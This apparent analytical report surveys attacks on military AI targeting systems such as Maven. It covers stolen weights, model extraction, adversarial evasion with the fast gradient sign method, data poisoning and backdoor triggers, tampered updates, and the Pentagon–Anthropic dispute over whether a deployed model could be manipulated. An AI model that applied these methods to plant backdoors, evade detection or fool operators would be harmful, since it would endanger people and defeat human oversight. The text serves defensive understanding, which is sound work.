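# Espionage and Tampering Against Military AI Targeting Systems

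## How AI targeting systems work and where they can be attacked

Military AI targeting systems help armed forces find possible targets, identify them and decide what to strike. They contain targeting models, which are machine-learning models that detect, classify or rank possible military targets. Armies build these models into decision-support systems, which combine data and model outputs into recommendations that people approve or reject. A rival that steals a targeting system learns what it can and cannot recognise. A rival may also be able to hide its own forces or misdirect the other side's weapons by corrupting the system or feeding it false data.

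The Maven Smart System, the United States military's main software of this kind, has the fullest public record. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to run machine learning over drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes between two products that now carry the Maven name. NGA Maven is the image-analysis tool of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), and the Maven Smart System is Palantir's package for combining intelligence of all kinds. The Maven Smart System takes in NGA Maven's results, so an error in the image models can reach the software that commanders use.

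Public knowledge of Maven comes from officials' speeches, Palantir's demonstrations and the work of a few researchers and reporters. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with members of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed the system in its exercises, but omits technical details because the system is in operation. Public sources therefore give a good account of what Maven does but little information about how often it is wrong.

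### One target's path through Maven

Suppose a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher stops beside a road. A satellite or drone photographs it, and a targeting model scans the picture. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with detections already marked. The detection appears on the user's screen as a yellow box around the truck, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

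In a step called data fusion, the Maven Smart System then puts the box on a map with whatever else the military holds about the place: radar returns, intercepted signals, documents, reports from friendly units and social media posts. Before this, analysts walked between terminals and compared printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, recalled that they spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data and 3 percent analysing it. Fusion can expose a mistake, since analysts have reason to recheck a "launcher" with none of the expected radio traffic around it. It can also reinforce a mistake, when a false report in one feed appears to confirm a misreading in another.

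An analyst checks the model's label and, if it looks right, moves the detection into a queue of possible targets. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes Stanley's public demonstration of this process in March 2026. A few clicks turn a detection into a target record, the software proposes courses of action, and the user picks one. A recommendation algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon reportedly also uses AI to rank possible targets in Iran by importance and to assess whether striking them is legal.

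Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are now used alongside the image models at this stage. A former NGA technology chief told Katrina Manson, a reporter whose book on Maven is a source for CSIS, that they can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude did this work in the Iran campaign, though the Pentagon has moved to replace it after a contract dispute. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that an official at one AI company worried that nobody there had validated its model for compiling target lists.

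Then a person approves the strike or refuses it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, a statement cited in a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Little human work may be needed after that approval. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that, according to Palantir representatives, the software can connect the sensor to the weapon once an operator has approved the target. Any false information the operator has not caught by then carries through to the strike.

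After the strike, sensors observe the site again and analysts record the damage in the same system. Developers meanwhile improve the models. During the Army's exercises, they worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, according to Probasco. Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, described a field tool that lets units create a new image model for their own needs in hours or days instead of the months it once took. New images from the field can therefore be used to train the next model, although officials have not said how much of the combat record is used this way.

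### Training, weights and the nature of a model's errors

Engineers can write a targeting model as a function, f(x; w), where x is the input, such as an image. The weights w are the numbers the model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. The output is a score for each possible label, perhaps 0.93 for "launcher" and 0.04 for "fuel truck".

To train the model, developers collect many examples, each an image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ. A training program runs the model on them, measures the error L on each one, and adjusts the weights w slightly to reduce the total error, Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ). It repeats this until the error barely falls. In use, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and only x changes. An attacker who copies w has the model, and one who alters w replaces it with a different model while the program and the user's display stay the same.

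A targeting model identifies a launcher by combining a great many weights, so a programmer can't find a faulty line of code, correct it and test the fix, as is usually possible with ordinary software. The model is right about most images that resemble its training examples but wrong about some, often with a high confidence score, and nobody can list those errors in advance. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, describes this as tolerable for models that identify vehicles, because operators can in principle check an identification and retrain a faulty model. It treats language models for intelligence analysis and planning as the harder case.

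An attacker can hide planted errors among the ones a model ordinarily makes. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. If a model were right 99 times in 100, a million detections would still contain 10,000 mistakes, and a handful planted by an enemy would look much like the rest.

### Three reported figures

Press accounts in spring 2026 credited Maven with more than 150 data sources, 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and more than 20,000 users. Tom's Hardware gives all three figures. The numbers of sources and users indicate how many ways into the system exist, and the hourly rate indicates how little time a person has to notice a false output. Officials' own statements support some of these figures better than others.

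The figure of 150 sources comes from demonstrations by Palantir, a contractor. Manson's reporting, cited by CSIS, puts the 2024 count at 179 for US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, and industry sources told CSIS that it has since grown substantially. "Over 150" is therefore plausible and probably low, but neither number comes from a named official.

The hourly rate is the weakest of the three. Tom's Hardware, citing a report in The Register, wrote that Whitworth told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. In May 2025, according to NGA's transcript of his speech, he said only that Army leaders were "trying to leverage Maven" to reach a thousand decisions an hour. Probasco had described the same goal a year earlier. Both meant decisions by people, including decisions to dismiss a target, and neither offered a measurement.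 According to AFCEA, a military communications association, John Cogbill, a general in the 18th Airborne Corps, used "1,000 decisions an hour" in 2024 as the name of a regular check on Maven's accuracy, and on the same occasion he gave the system a "C".

Strikes have run far below that rate. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign, or about 42 an hour. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 14 an hour. Recommendations can outnumber strikes many times over, so these counts do not refute the larger figure. They also do not measure what AI contributed. Manson made that point in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), explaining that Central Command had confirmed it was using AI tools but had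 not named Maven, which she identified through her own reporting. Pentagon officials have since credited Maven openly.

The figure of 20,000 users was real but a year old by spring 2026. Whitworth gave it in May 2025 for users of NGA Maven. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

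### Systems in other countries

*Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes similar decision-support software as central to what Chinese strategists call intelligentized warfare, which uses AI in command, information processing and planning rather than only in autonomous weapons. Chinese military writers stress data fusion, which suggests that their systems will share Maven's dependence on many feeds. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting sophisticated decision-support systems, and adds that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. If so, a state can get some of this capability without building a targeting model.

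The best-known system is Israel's Lavender, which disaffected military sources described to +972 Magazine. *AI is a bureaucratic technology* relays their account that, early in the Gaza war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists of people to kill without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp". Tom's Hardware reports that Maven, an American system, supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022.

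### Four points of attack

An adversary can attack the function f(x; w) by gaining inside access to the weights w and the surrounding software, changing the examples from which the model learns, or manipulating the live input x. It can also influence the people who act on the output, without touching the system.

Espionage is the secret acquisition of protected information, here a model's weights, training data or software. A spy who copied the weights of an American vehicle detector could test camouflage patterns on the copy until one defeated it. Researchers call such knowledge of a model's internals white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. An intruder who can also write to the system could replace the weights, producing a corrupted targeting model, meaning one whose behaviour an adversary has changed through its training data, weights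 or software.

Maven's openness is part of its appeal, but it also widens this route of attack. By Probasco's count, at least 21 private companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop the Army's version. Users can also write custom code and build their own AI models on Maven (Breaking Defense, 2024). The Marines' earlier licence limited them to one secret-level network, but the new one covers any applicable network. A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left "a lot of flaws" in the system's security. This is an informed suspicion, as the official pointed to no breach.

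Attackers do face barriers. Mazol says the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so that work stays on secure computers. NGA has also begun to accredit image models, partly for security, but had finished only two by May 2025.

**Training data.** Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of an enemy drone that learns from manipulated data and then misidentifies American vehicles. One simple method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels on the images. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as a pattern, object or phrase, appears in the input. A detector with a backdoor might find launchers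 in every acceptance test but miss any launcher with a certain mark painted on its roof.

An attacker can do this without entering a military network. Conti considers the United States particularly exposed because its military and defence-related systems rely on open-source, commercial or foreign-derived datasets. Stanley has said that the Pentagon will adopt commercial AI models and customise them with its own data, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) points out that companies train such general-purpose models partly on public data. An adversary could therefore try to corrupt a model before it reaches the Pentagon. Retraining models on field data offers a slower path, since an enemy who knows that the images will be used for training has a reason to stage what the sensors see. A later section covers experiments on how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

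**Live inputs.** Evasion means shaping an input so that an untampered model misreads it. A former CIA official writing in The Cipher Brief imagines vehicles with a pattern on them that makes a reconnaissance drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. The enemy hasn't hacked anything, and the camera records the vehicles correctly, but the model misclassifies them. Spoofing introduces the error earlier, in the signal, so even a perfect model would pass it on. The attacker sends a false position or radar return that a sensor or database accepts as real, so that, for instance, a warship appears on the map in an empty stretch of sea.

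Maven's range of inputs matters most at this stage because an adversary can contribute to some of them as easily as anyone else. Satellite images come from equipment that the United States or its suppliers control, but Maven also uses social media posts and, according to the Brennan Center, information from data brokers.

An adversary can attack a targeting system through the people who rely on its output. Watson argues that commanders keep formal authority, but AI systems determine which information they see and which targets come first, before they exercise any judgment. The adversary can exploit users' trust by slipping a false target into a list that tired analysts have found reliable all week, or it can undermine that trust. Conti notes that an army that comes to doubt its targeting algorithms may go back to slower human methods, and a few conspicuous errors could cause this even if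 the rest of the system were sound.

Smaller targeting staffs leave less human scrutiny for each target. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of a celebrated 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000. This is more efficient, but it makes each person responsible for roughly a hundred times as many targets. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that misidentified targets can get through even when a human is formally in control.

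### Tampering, accident and jamming

Most of a model's errors are not caused by deliberate tampering. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Army's exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Cogbill warned in 2024 that the input data or the algorithm itself could lead users to the wrong conclusion. An accidental error and a planted fault can look identical on the screen, such as a box around the wrong truck. To tell them apart, investigators need provenance, a verifiable record of where the data and the model came from and who changed them.

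Jamming differs from both because it takes information away. A jammer covers a radio or radar signal with noise, and the operator usually sees that a feed has gone dead or turned to static. Spoofing is harder to notice because the feed keeps running with plausible content. An attacker can combine the two, since an operator who has lost three good feeds to jamming will rely more on a fourth that is spoofed.

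The public evidence for accidental error, jamming, spying and spoofing varies widely. Soldiers and generals who use Maven have given first-hand accounts of accidental error. The evidence for jamming includes official statements of capability. Whitworth said that China and Russia have both deployed ground-based weapons against satellites, including electronic warfare systems. States have long spied on weapons programmes. Spoofing is also an established practice, since ships and aircraft near recent war zones have received false satellite-navigation positions, but these cases do not show that anyone has fooled a targeting model.

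There is much less public evidence of poisoning and backdoors. No state has publicly confirmed corrupting another's targeting model in this way, or been publicly shown to have done so. Conti writes that adversaries are "actively developing" the threat but names no instance. The Cipher Brief's contributor says that attackers have exploited some weaknesses of AI systems, but the article's military cases are imagined. Shaza Arif, in an article for The Forge, an Australian defence journal, gives land, air and sea examples, all describing what could happen. Secrecy could explain some of the lack of evidence, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden and a victim who found one would have good reason not to disclose it. The lack of evidence is equally consistent with nobody having managed such an attack yet.

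## Breaking in: stolen models and altered target data

An intruder in a targeting system can copy its models and data, which leaves the system working as before, or alter them, which produces a corrupted targeting model or a false target record. Both usually begin with the same initial access, so a defender who finds an intruder may not know which was planned. That uncertainty can later affect escalation between states.

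The evidence comes from a laboratory experiment, court records in a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers, and spying and sabotage against other kinds of systems. None of the cases below involves stolen weights from a targeting model in military service.

### What a spy would take

A model's weights are the obvious thing to steal, and the file can be small. An image detector with 50 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, about as much as a short video. A language model with 500 billion weights would take up a terabyte at the same precision and be much harder to move out of a guarded network unnoticed.

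Training images and their labels show what a model was trained on and what was left out. If every launcher in the collection stands on bare desert, an enemy can guess that the model is weaker on launchers parked among trees. The images also reveal which vehicles the model's owner has photographed, from what angle and how sharply. A thief can also use the images and labels to train an imitation of the model.

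Test results may be more useful to an enemy, page for page, than anything else on the network. An enemy who steals a report listing a model's weaknesses, such as the trouble one Maven algorithm had with changing weather, doesn't have to find them himself.

An enemy that obtains a target list needs no machine-learning skill to exploit it. It can check which of its launchers are listed and move only those. Information about mobile targets goes out of date within hours or days, but the rules for approving strikes stay useful much longer. These rules might set the minimum confidence score for a detection or the number of independent sources that must agree. An enemy that knows a strike requires both an image and an intercepted radio signal may be able to prevent the strike by keeping its radio silent.

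### Why a copy of the model helps

An attacker with white-box access can run the training calculation in the other direction, holding the weights w fixed and adjusting the image x to increase the error L. The simplest published method, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; w), y))

Here ∇ₓ L shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would push the model further from the correct label y. The number ε keeps each change small. The calculation requires the model's weights, w, so an attacker without them has to train a substitute model, compute the changes on that, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the real model.

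In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much each piece of inside knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures of everyday things, until it labelled 73 percent of them correctly. They then attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker different information each time, and repeated the least informed attack with blurred training images.

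| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |
| Neither, and the attacker's own training images were blurred | 20% |

The black-box attacker did 55 percentage points of damage, compared with 65 for an attacker with full knowledge. Stealing the weights added only two points for someone who already had the training data and the design. If this result carries over to larger models, a defender who secures the weights but shares the training images freely with contractors gains little protection. It may not carry over, because Zhang and colleagues chose a simple network and image set so that the tests would run quickly. They warned that results would vary from case to case and recommended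 that the Pentagon repeat the tests on the models it uses.

The experiment also understates how useful a copy of the model is, because it measures only average accuracy. In the black-box case, the model still labelled 18 of every 100 altered pictures correctly, and the attacker could not tell beforehand which ones. An attacker with the weights can test all 100 on the copy first and discard the failures. This matters a good deal to an army hiding ten launchers, since the discovery of one may give away the rest. The attacker can also keep a pattern away from the other side's sensors until it works on the copy.

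An attacker with a copy of a targeting model still has to fool it under physical conditions. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of three vehicle detectors and tried to hide a Jeep from a drone. Patterns added digitally to the images cut detection almost to zero, but printed patterns on the real Jeep stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet. A later section covers such disguises.

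Stolen weights are less useful once the victim changes models. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spares, each trained on a separate portion of the data, so that an army that suspects a theft can switch to one the thief has never seen. Networks each trained on a third of the data were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for a single network trained on all of it. Because the spares were weaker from the start, the researchers thought the idea worth considering only where theft of the weights was likely.

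### Imitating a model by asking it questions

An attacker who can use a model may not need to steal it. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs xᵢ, records the answers f(xᵢ; w), and trains a second model g, with its own weights v, to give the same answers. Training adjusts v to minimise Σ D(g(xᵢ; v), f(xᵢ; w)), where D measures how far two answers differ. The victim's model supplies the labels, which would otherwise take human annotators a long time to produce. The copy also reproduces the original's mistakes, which are more useful than its correct answers to someone planning a deception.

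*When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal commentary by US Army Reserve captain Scott Pleasants, describes extraction as a way to steal a model by querying it, without a break-in. Pleasants writes that a surprisingly small number of queries is enough to make a good copy of many kinds of model, and that language models can automate the queries and spread them over many internet addresses to avoid usage limits. He does not say how many queries are needed or give an example of anyone extracting a military model.

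Outsiders can't submit pictures to a model on a classified network, so an enemy would need someone with an account. Maven's growth has made such people easier to find, but an unusual number of queries from one account should stand out if anyone is checking. Where the Pentagon has adapted a commercial model, an enemy could instead become a customer and study the commercial version. How well the findings apply to the military version would depend on how much the later training changed the model, which outsiders can't measure.

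### Four routes to the inside

**Network intrusion.** The most-cited case concerns a phone app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. Its developer, the artillery officer Yaroslav Sherstuk, said that it had some 9,000 users and cut the time needed to process a target from minutes to under 15 seconds. *Danger Close* (2016), a report by the American security company CrowdStrike, described a version of the app that contained spyware and had circulated on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. The spyware could collect a phone's communications and rough location. CrowdStrike attributed it to Fancy Bear, a hacking group that the company linked to Russian military intelligence, and suggested that the spyware might have helped Russian forces find the guns.

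The malware's existence is well documented. CrySyS, a Hungarian security laboratory, also analysed the sample and found similarities to earlier Fancy Bear tools, though it noted that someone could fake them. The claim about the malware's battlefield effect has not held up well. CrowdStrike first cited reporting that Ukraine had lost over 80 percent of its D-30s. In March 2017 it added a correction from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, which put combat losses at 15 to 20 percent of the pre-war stock. The old figure still appears further down the same page.

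SecurityWeek's *Experts Doubt Russia Used Malware to Track Ukrainian Troops* collects further objections. The malware did not use GPS, and location from phone masts is imprecise. Each user also had to get an activation code from Sherstuk personally, so Jeffrey Carr, a security consultant, argued that the infected copy might never have reached any soldier's phone. CrowdStrike stood by its findings, but its full report placed the app only in a "possible training or operational role" in at least one unit. Novotný's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)* records that Ukrainian army officials denied both the report and the alleged losses, and that the separatists still needed drones to find the guns' exact positions. Although the case is good evidence that someone tried to get into targeting software, it does little to show that guns were lost as a result.

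**Recruited insiders.** Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst with a top-secret clearance, pleaded guilty in August 2024 to selling sensitive military documents to a contact in Hong Kong whom he suspected of having ties to the Chinese government. The Justice Department says he handed over at least 92 documents for about $42,000, including some on rocket artillery and lessons from the war in Ukraine. Schultz sold no models, but an analyst with the same access to a targeting system could get its test reports and target lists just as easily, and an image detector is small enough to fit on a memory card.

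**Contractors and software suppliers.** In 2020 Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update of Orion, network-management software from the Texan company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers followed good security practice by installing the update, which was genuine and signed by SolarWinds. The hackers then spied on a much smaller number of them, including several US federal agencies. SolarWinds confirmed the compromise, and the US government attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied involvement.

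Commercial AI models reach the military along a similar chain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the chain for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and cloud companies help to test it before it goes into service. Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting before it received a top-secret facility clearance. A spy could steal the model from any organisation in the chain that holds a copy, and the military's own network may well be the best guarded.

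A drone that selects targets without a radio link has to carry its AI model on board, and some of these drones land intact in enemy territory. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, which could search for and select targets by itself. The agency identified its computer as a Chinese-made unit built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor for running AI models. These claims come from one side in the war describing the other's equipment. The claim about the hardware is plausible because the processor is on general sale, but it is harder to judge from the parts how well the drone selects targets.

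Someone who finds the processor may still be unable to recover the weights, which may be encrypted in memory or erased by the drone when it crashes. If the weights are readable, the finder has white-box access. If they are unreadable but the computer still runs, the finder can show its camera pictures of vehicles for weeks, with no administrator watching for odd queries. Capture thus makes extraction practical for models that have no public interface. It would be less useful against a system such as Maven, which keeps its larger models on servers far from the front.

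### Cheaper intrusion

Each of these routes has so far needed skilled people, but AI is taking over part of their work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company briefed senior officials on the model before letting outsiders use it, and cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. These steps suggest that both the company and the government considered the model important to computer security. A model that helps defenders find software weaknesses can generally help attackers find the same ones.

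The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests their intrusion skills partly on simulated networks, where a model must get from an initial foothold to a protected target. When a model succeeds, a state can use computing time in place of a skilled team and attempt intrusions against many contractors at once. This increases the risk most for small suppliers, because the shortage of skilled intruders has given them some protection until now.

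But a simulated network is a poor stand-in for a classified one. Its designers know that a path to the goal exists. They may leave out the security staff who would notice a clumsy move and cut the connection, and a failed attempt in a simulation has no consequences for the attacker. A model can't cross a physical gap between networks through software skill alone, so someone still has to bring in a laptop or a drive. An intruder who wants to alter target data must also know what a convincing record looks like, which takes military knowledge. Cheaper intrusion probably matters soonest for stealing from companies, and much less for changing a target on a closed military network.

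### Changing weights, records and updates

An intruder who can write to a system as well as read it has to choose between subtle tampering and open destruction. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone able to alter sensor data inside a military network could also do something more destructive. Wiping a server disables it at once, but its owners will know. Subtle tampering is the better choice only if the enemy's continued trust in the system is worth more to the intruder than an outage, perhaps because a particular convoy has to get through unseen next month.

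An intruder might alter a model's weights so that it misses one type of vehicle. A careless change would make the model worse at everything, so the intruder needs a copy of the model to develop a change that leaves ordinary performance intact. Theft therefore often has to come before tampering. An analyst would be unlikely to notice the change on screen, because a missed launcher looks like empty ground. Checking the file against a digital fingerprint of the original would easily reveal the change, provided someone had recorded one.

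Changing a target record takes far less skill. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so changing the third decimal place by one moves a point about 110 metres, enough to shift it from a barracks to the building across the road. The outlines of friendly forces and no-strike zones on the Maven display also come from stored data. An intruder could relabel a friendly unit as hostile or delete a hospital from the no-strike list. The deletion would be harder to notice, because nothing on the map shows that an outline is missing. They could also add a false no-strike zone around a real missile depot.

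Some of these record changes would probably be discovered much sooner than others. If a strike hits the wrong building and kills people, investigators compare the coordinates with the images and the database's log of changes. Nobody has a reason to investigate when an army spares a depot because a record lists it as a school. An enemy who wants its tampering to last will therefore do better to use it to protect its own forces than to misdirect the other side's weapons.

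A tampered update reaches the most sites, because every site that trusts the supplier installs it. It is also the hardest attack to arrange, since the attacker must get into the supplier's process for building or delivering the software. The comparison below is inferred from how such systems work, not from recorded attacks.

| Change | Difficulty | What might expose it | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|
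| Altered weights | High: write access, and a copy to prepare on | A fingerprint that no longer matches; a pattern of missed targets | Until a clean model replaces it |
| Altered coordinates or labels | Moderate: rights in the database and knowledge of its format | Disagreement with fresh images; the log of changes | Hours for a vehicle, possibly years for a building |
| Tampered update | Very high: control of a supplier's build or delivery process | Tests before acceptance; odd behaviour at many sites | Until a clean version replaces it everywhere |

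Frequent model replacement limits how long altered weights stay in use. On the 90-day cycle of the Army's exercises, a change made directly to a deployed model might last three months at most. An intruder who reached the training data instead could corrupt each new version, a method the next section covers.

### Could a supplier change a model in military use?

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over this in two courts in 2026. The Pentagon had asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In early March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic sued over both.

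The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with its model remotely. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a four-page memo that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. In its first court filing in March, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department made the same argument and added that the company might interfere if it disapproved of how the military was using its technology.

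Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing this. In April it told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch" for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that a deployed model is static, and that Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. The company also cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a full replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Much of this evidence came from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business and therefore an interested party. The government offered nothing to rebut it, however, and relied on his account of the testing in its own argument.

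The government then changed its position. On 17 March Michael had called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the model before or during an operation. His next statement, a week later, dealt only with the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that the department's true concern was a "poisoned" new version, not real-time access.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It observed that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, and found no reason to suspect that Anthropic planned to. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She also noted that the Pentagon had never explained why its own tests would fail to catch a tampered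 model.

The appeals court in Washington decided the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that building restrictions into a model through training counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation of Claude's design. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, and warned that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

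The two rulings agree more on the technical facts than their outcomes suggest. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that in Washington, too, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

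If Ramasamy's account is right, breaking into Anthropic's offices would not give a foreign spy control of the copy already running on a military network. The spy would have to corrupt the next version during training and get it past the Pentagon's tests. Those tests compare the model's answers to realistic prompts with a baseline, so they would detect a general decline more readily than a fault that appears only in rare conditions. The account covers one company's language model. Other suppliers to Maven may deliver image models differently, and some may still be able to patch their software remotely after delivery.

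### Stuxnet and its limits as a precedent

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, remains the clearest case of sabotage hidden by a normal-looking display. It attacked the controllers of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analyzed the code and found that one version recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings, then played them to the control room in a loop while it interfered with the valves and raised the pressure in the centrifuges. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Its technical workings are very well documented because hundreds of researchers have had the code.

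Several features of the Stuxnet attack carry over to targeting systems. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the worm probably came in on removable drives or contractors' laptops. The New York Times reported in 2011 that its makers had first tested it in Israel on centrifuges of the same type. A stolen targeting model would let an attacker rehearse in the same way. The damage at Natanz looked like the ordinary breakdowns of unreliable machines, and planted errors in a detector can likewise look like its usual ones.

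In October 2022 Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, tripped circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations through the grid's own management software while missiles were striking Ukrainian cities. Writing in Small Wars Journal, Pleasants predicts that the same patient method will work against military AI, but he names no case in which anyone has tried it on a targeting model.

The comparison with Stuxnet is weakest on what the victims could see. Natanz's operators monitored their centrifuges through equipment that the worm controlled, so it could falsify all the readings they relied on. Maven's users have many separate feeds, and an intruder who changes a database record has not changed the satellite image of the same spot. To deceive an analyst as thoroughly as Stuxnet deceived the operators, the intruder would have to corrupt every feed the analyst might check, or count on the analyst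 not checking. Analysts are more likely to skip the check when a small staff handles a long list of targets.

The centrifuges at Natanz ran in much the same way for months, so Stuxnet's makers could predict the effect of each command. A targeting model processes images of new terrain, weather and vehicles every day, and its owners keep replacing it. An alteration that worked in rehearsal might have no effect in a real operation, or might cause a noticeable error too early, on an image the attacker hadn't tested. A person also has to approve each strike, whereas Stuxnet's commands took effect without human approval.

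Tampering that makes a targeting model miss a certain launcher is harder to detect than the sabotage at Natanz was. The Iranian engineers could count broken centrifuges and know that something was wrong, even if they misjudged the cause. Analysts using the altered model have no such evidence unless another sensor or a soldier on the ground happens to find a launcher the model missed.

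## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who poisons a model's training data doesn't need access to the finished model, because the victim's own engineers train the fault into the weights. Any fingerprint they record afterwards is taken from the corrupted targeting model, so the file will pass every later check against it. The attacker may not have to break into anything either, because much of the data used to train a military model comes from outside the military.

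Almost all the evidence on these attacks comes from laboratories. Researchers can reliably plant backdoors in programs that classify small images, and they have planted simple ones in language models with very little poisoned text. A Dutch test on images of military vehicles gave much weaker results.

### The attacker's two-level problem

Training looks for the weights w that make the total error Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) as small as possible. A poisoner can't set w directly and has to work through the examples. If D is the clean training data and P is the set of poisoned examples, the problem has two levels:

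choose P to minimise A(w*), where w* is the w that minimises Σ L(f(x; w), y) over D and P together

The lower level is the victim's ordinary training run. At the upper level, A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker looks for training data for which the best-fitting model also serves the attacker's goal.

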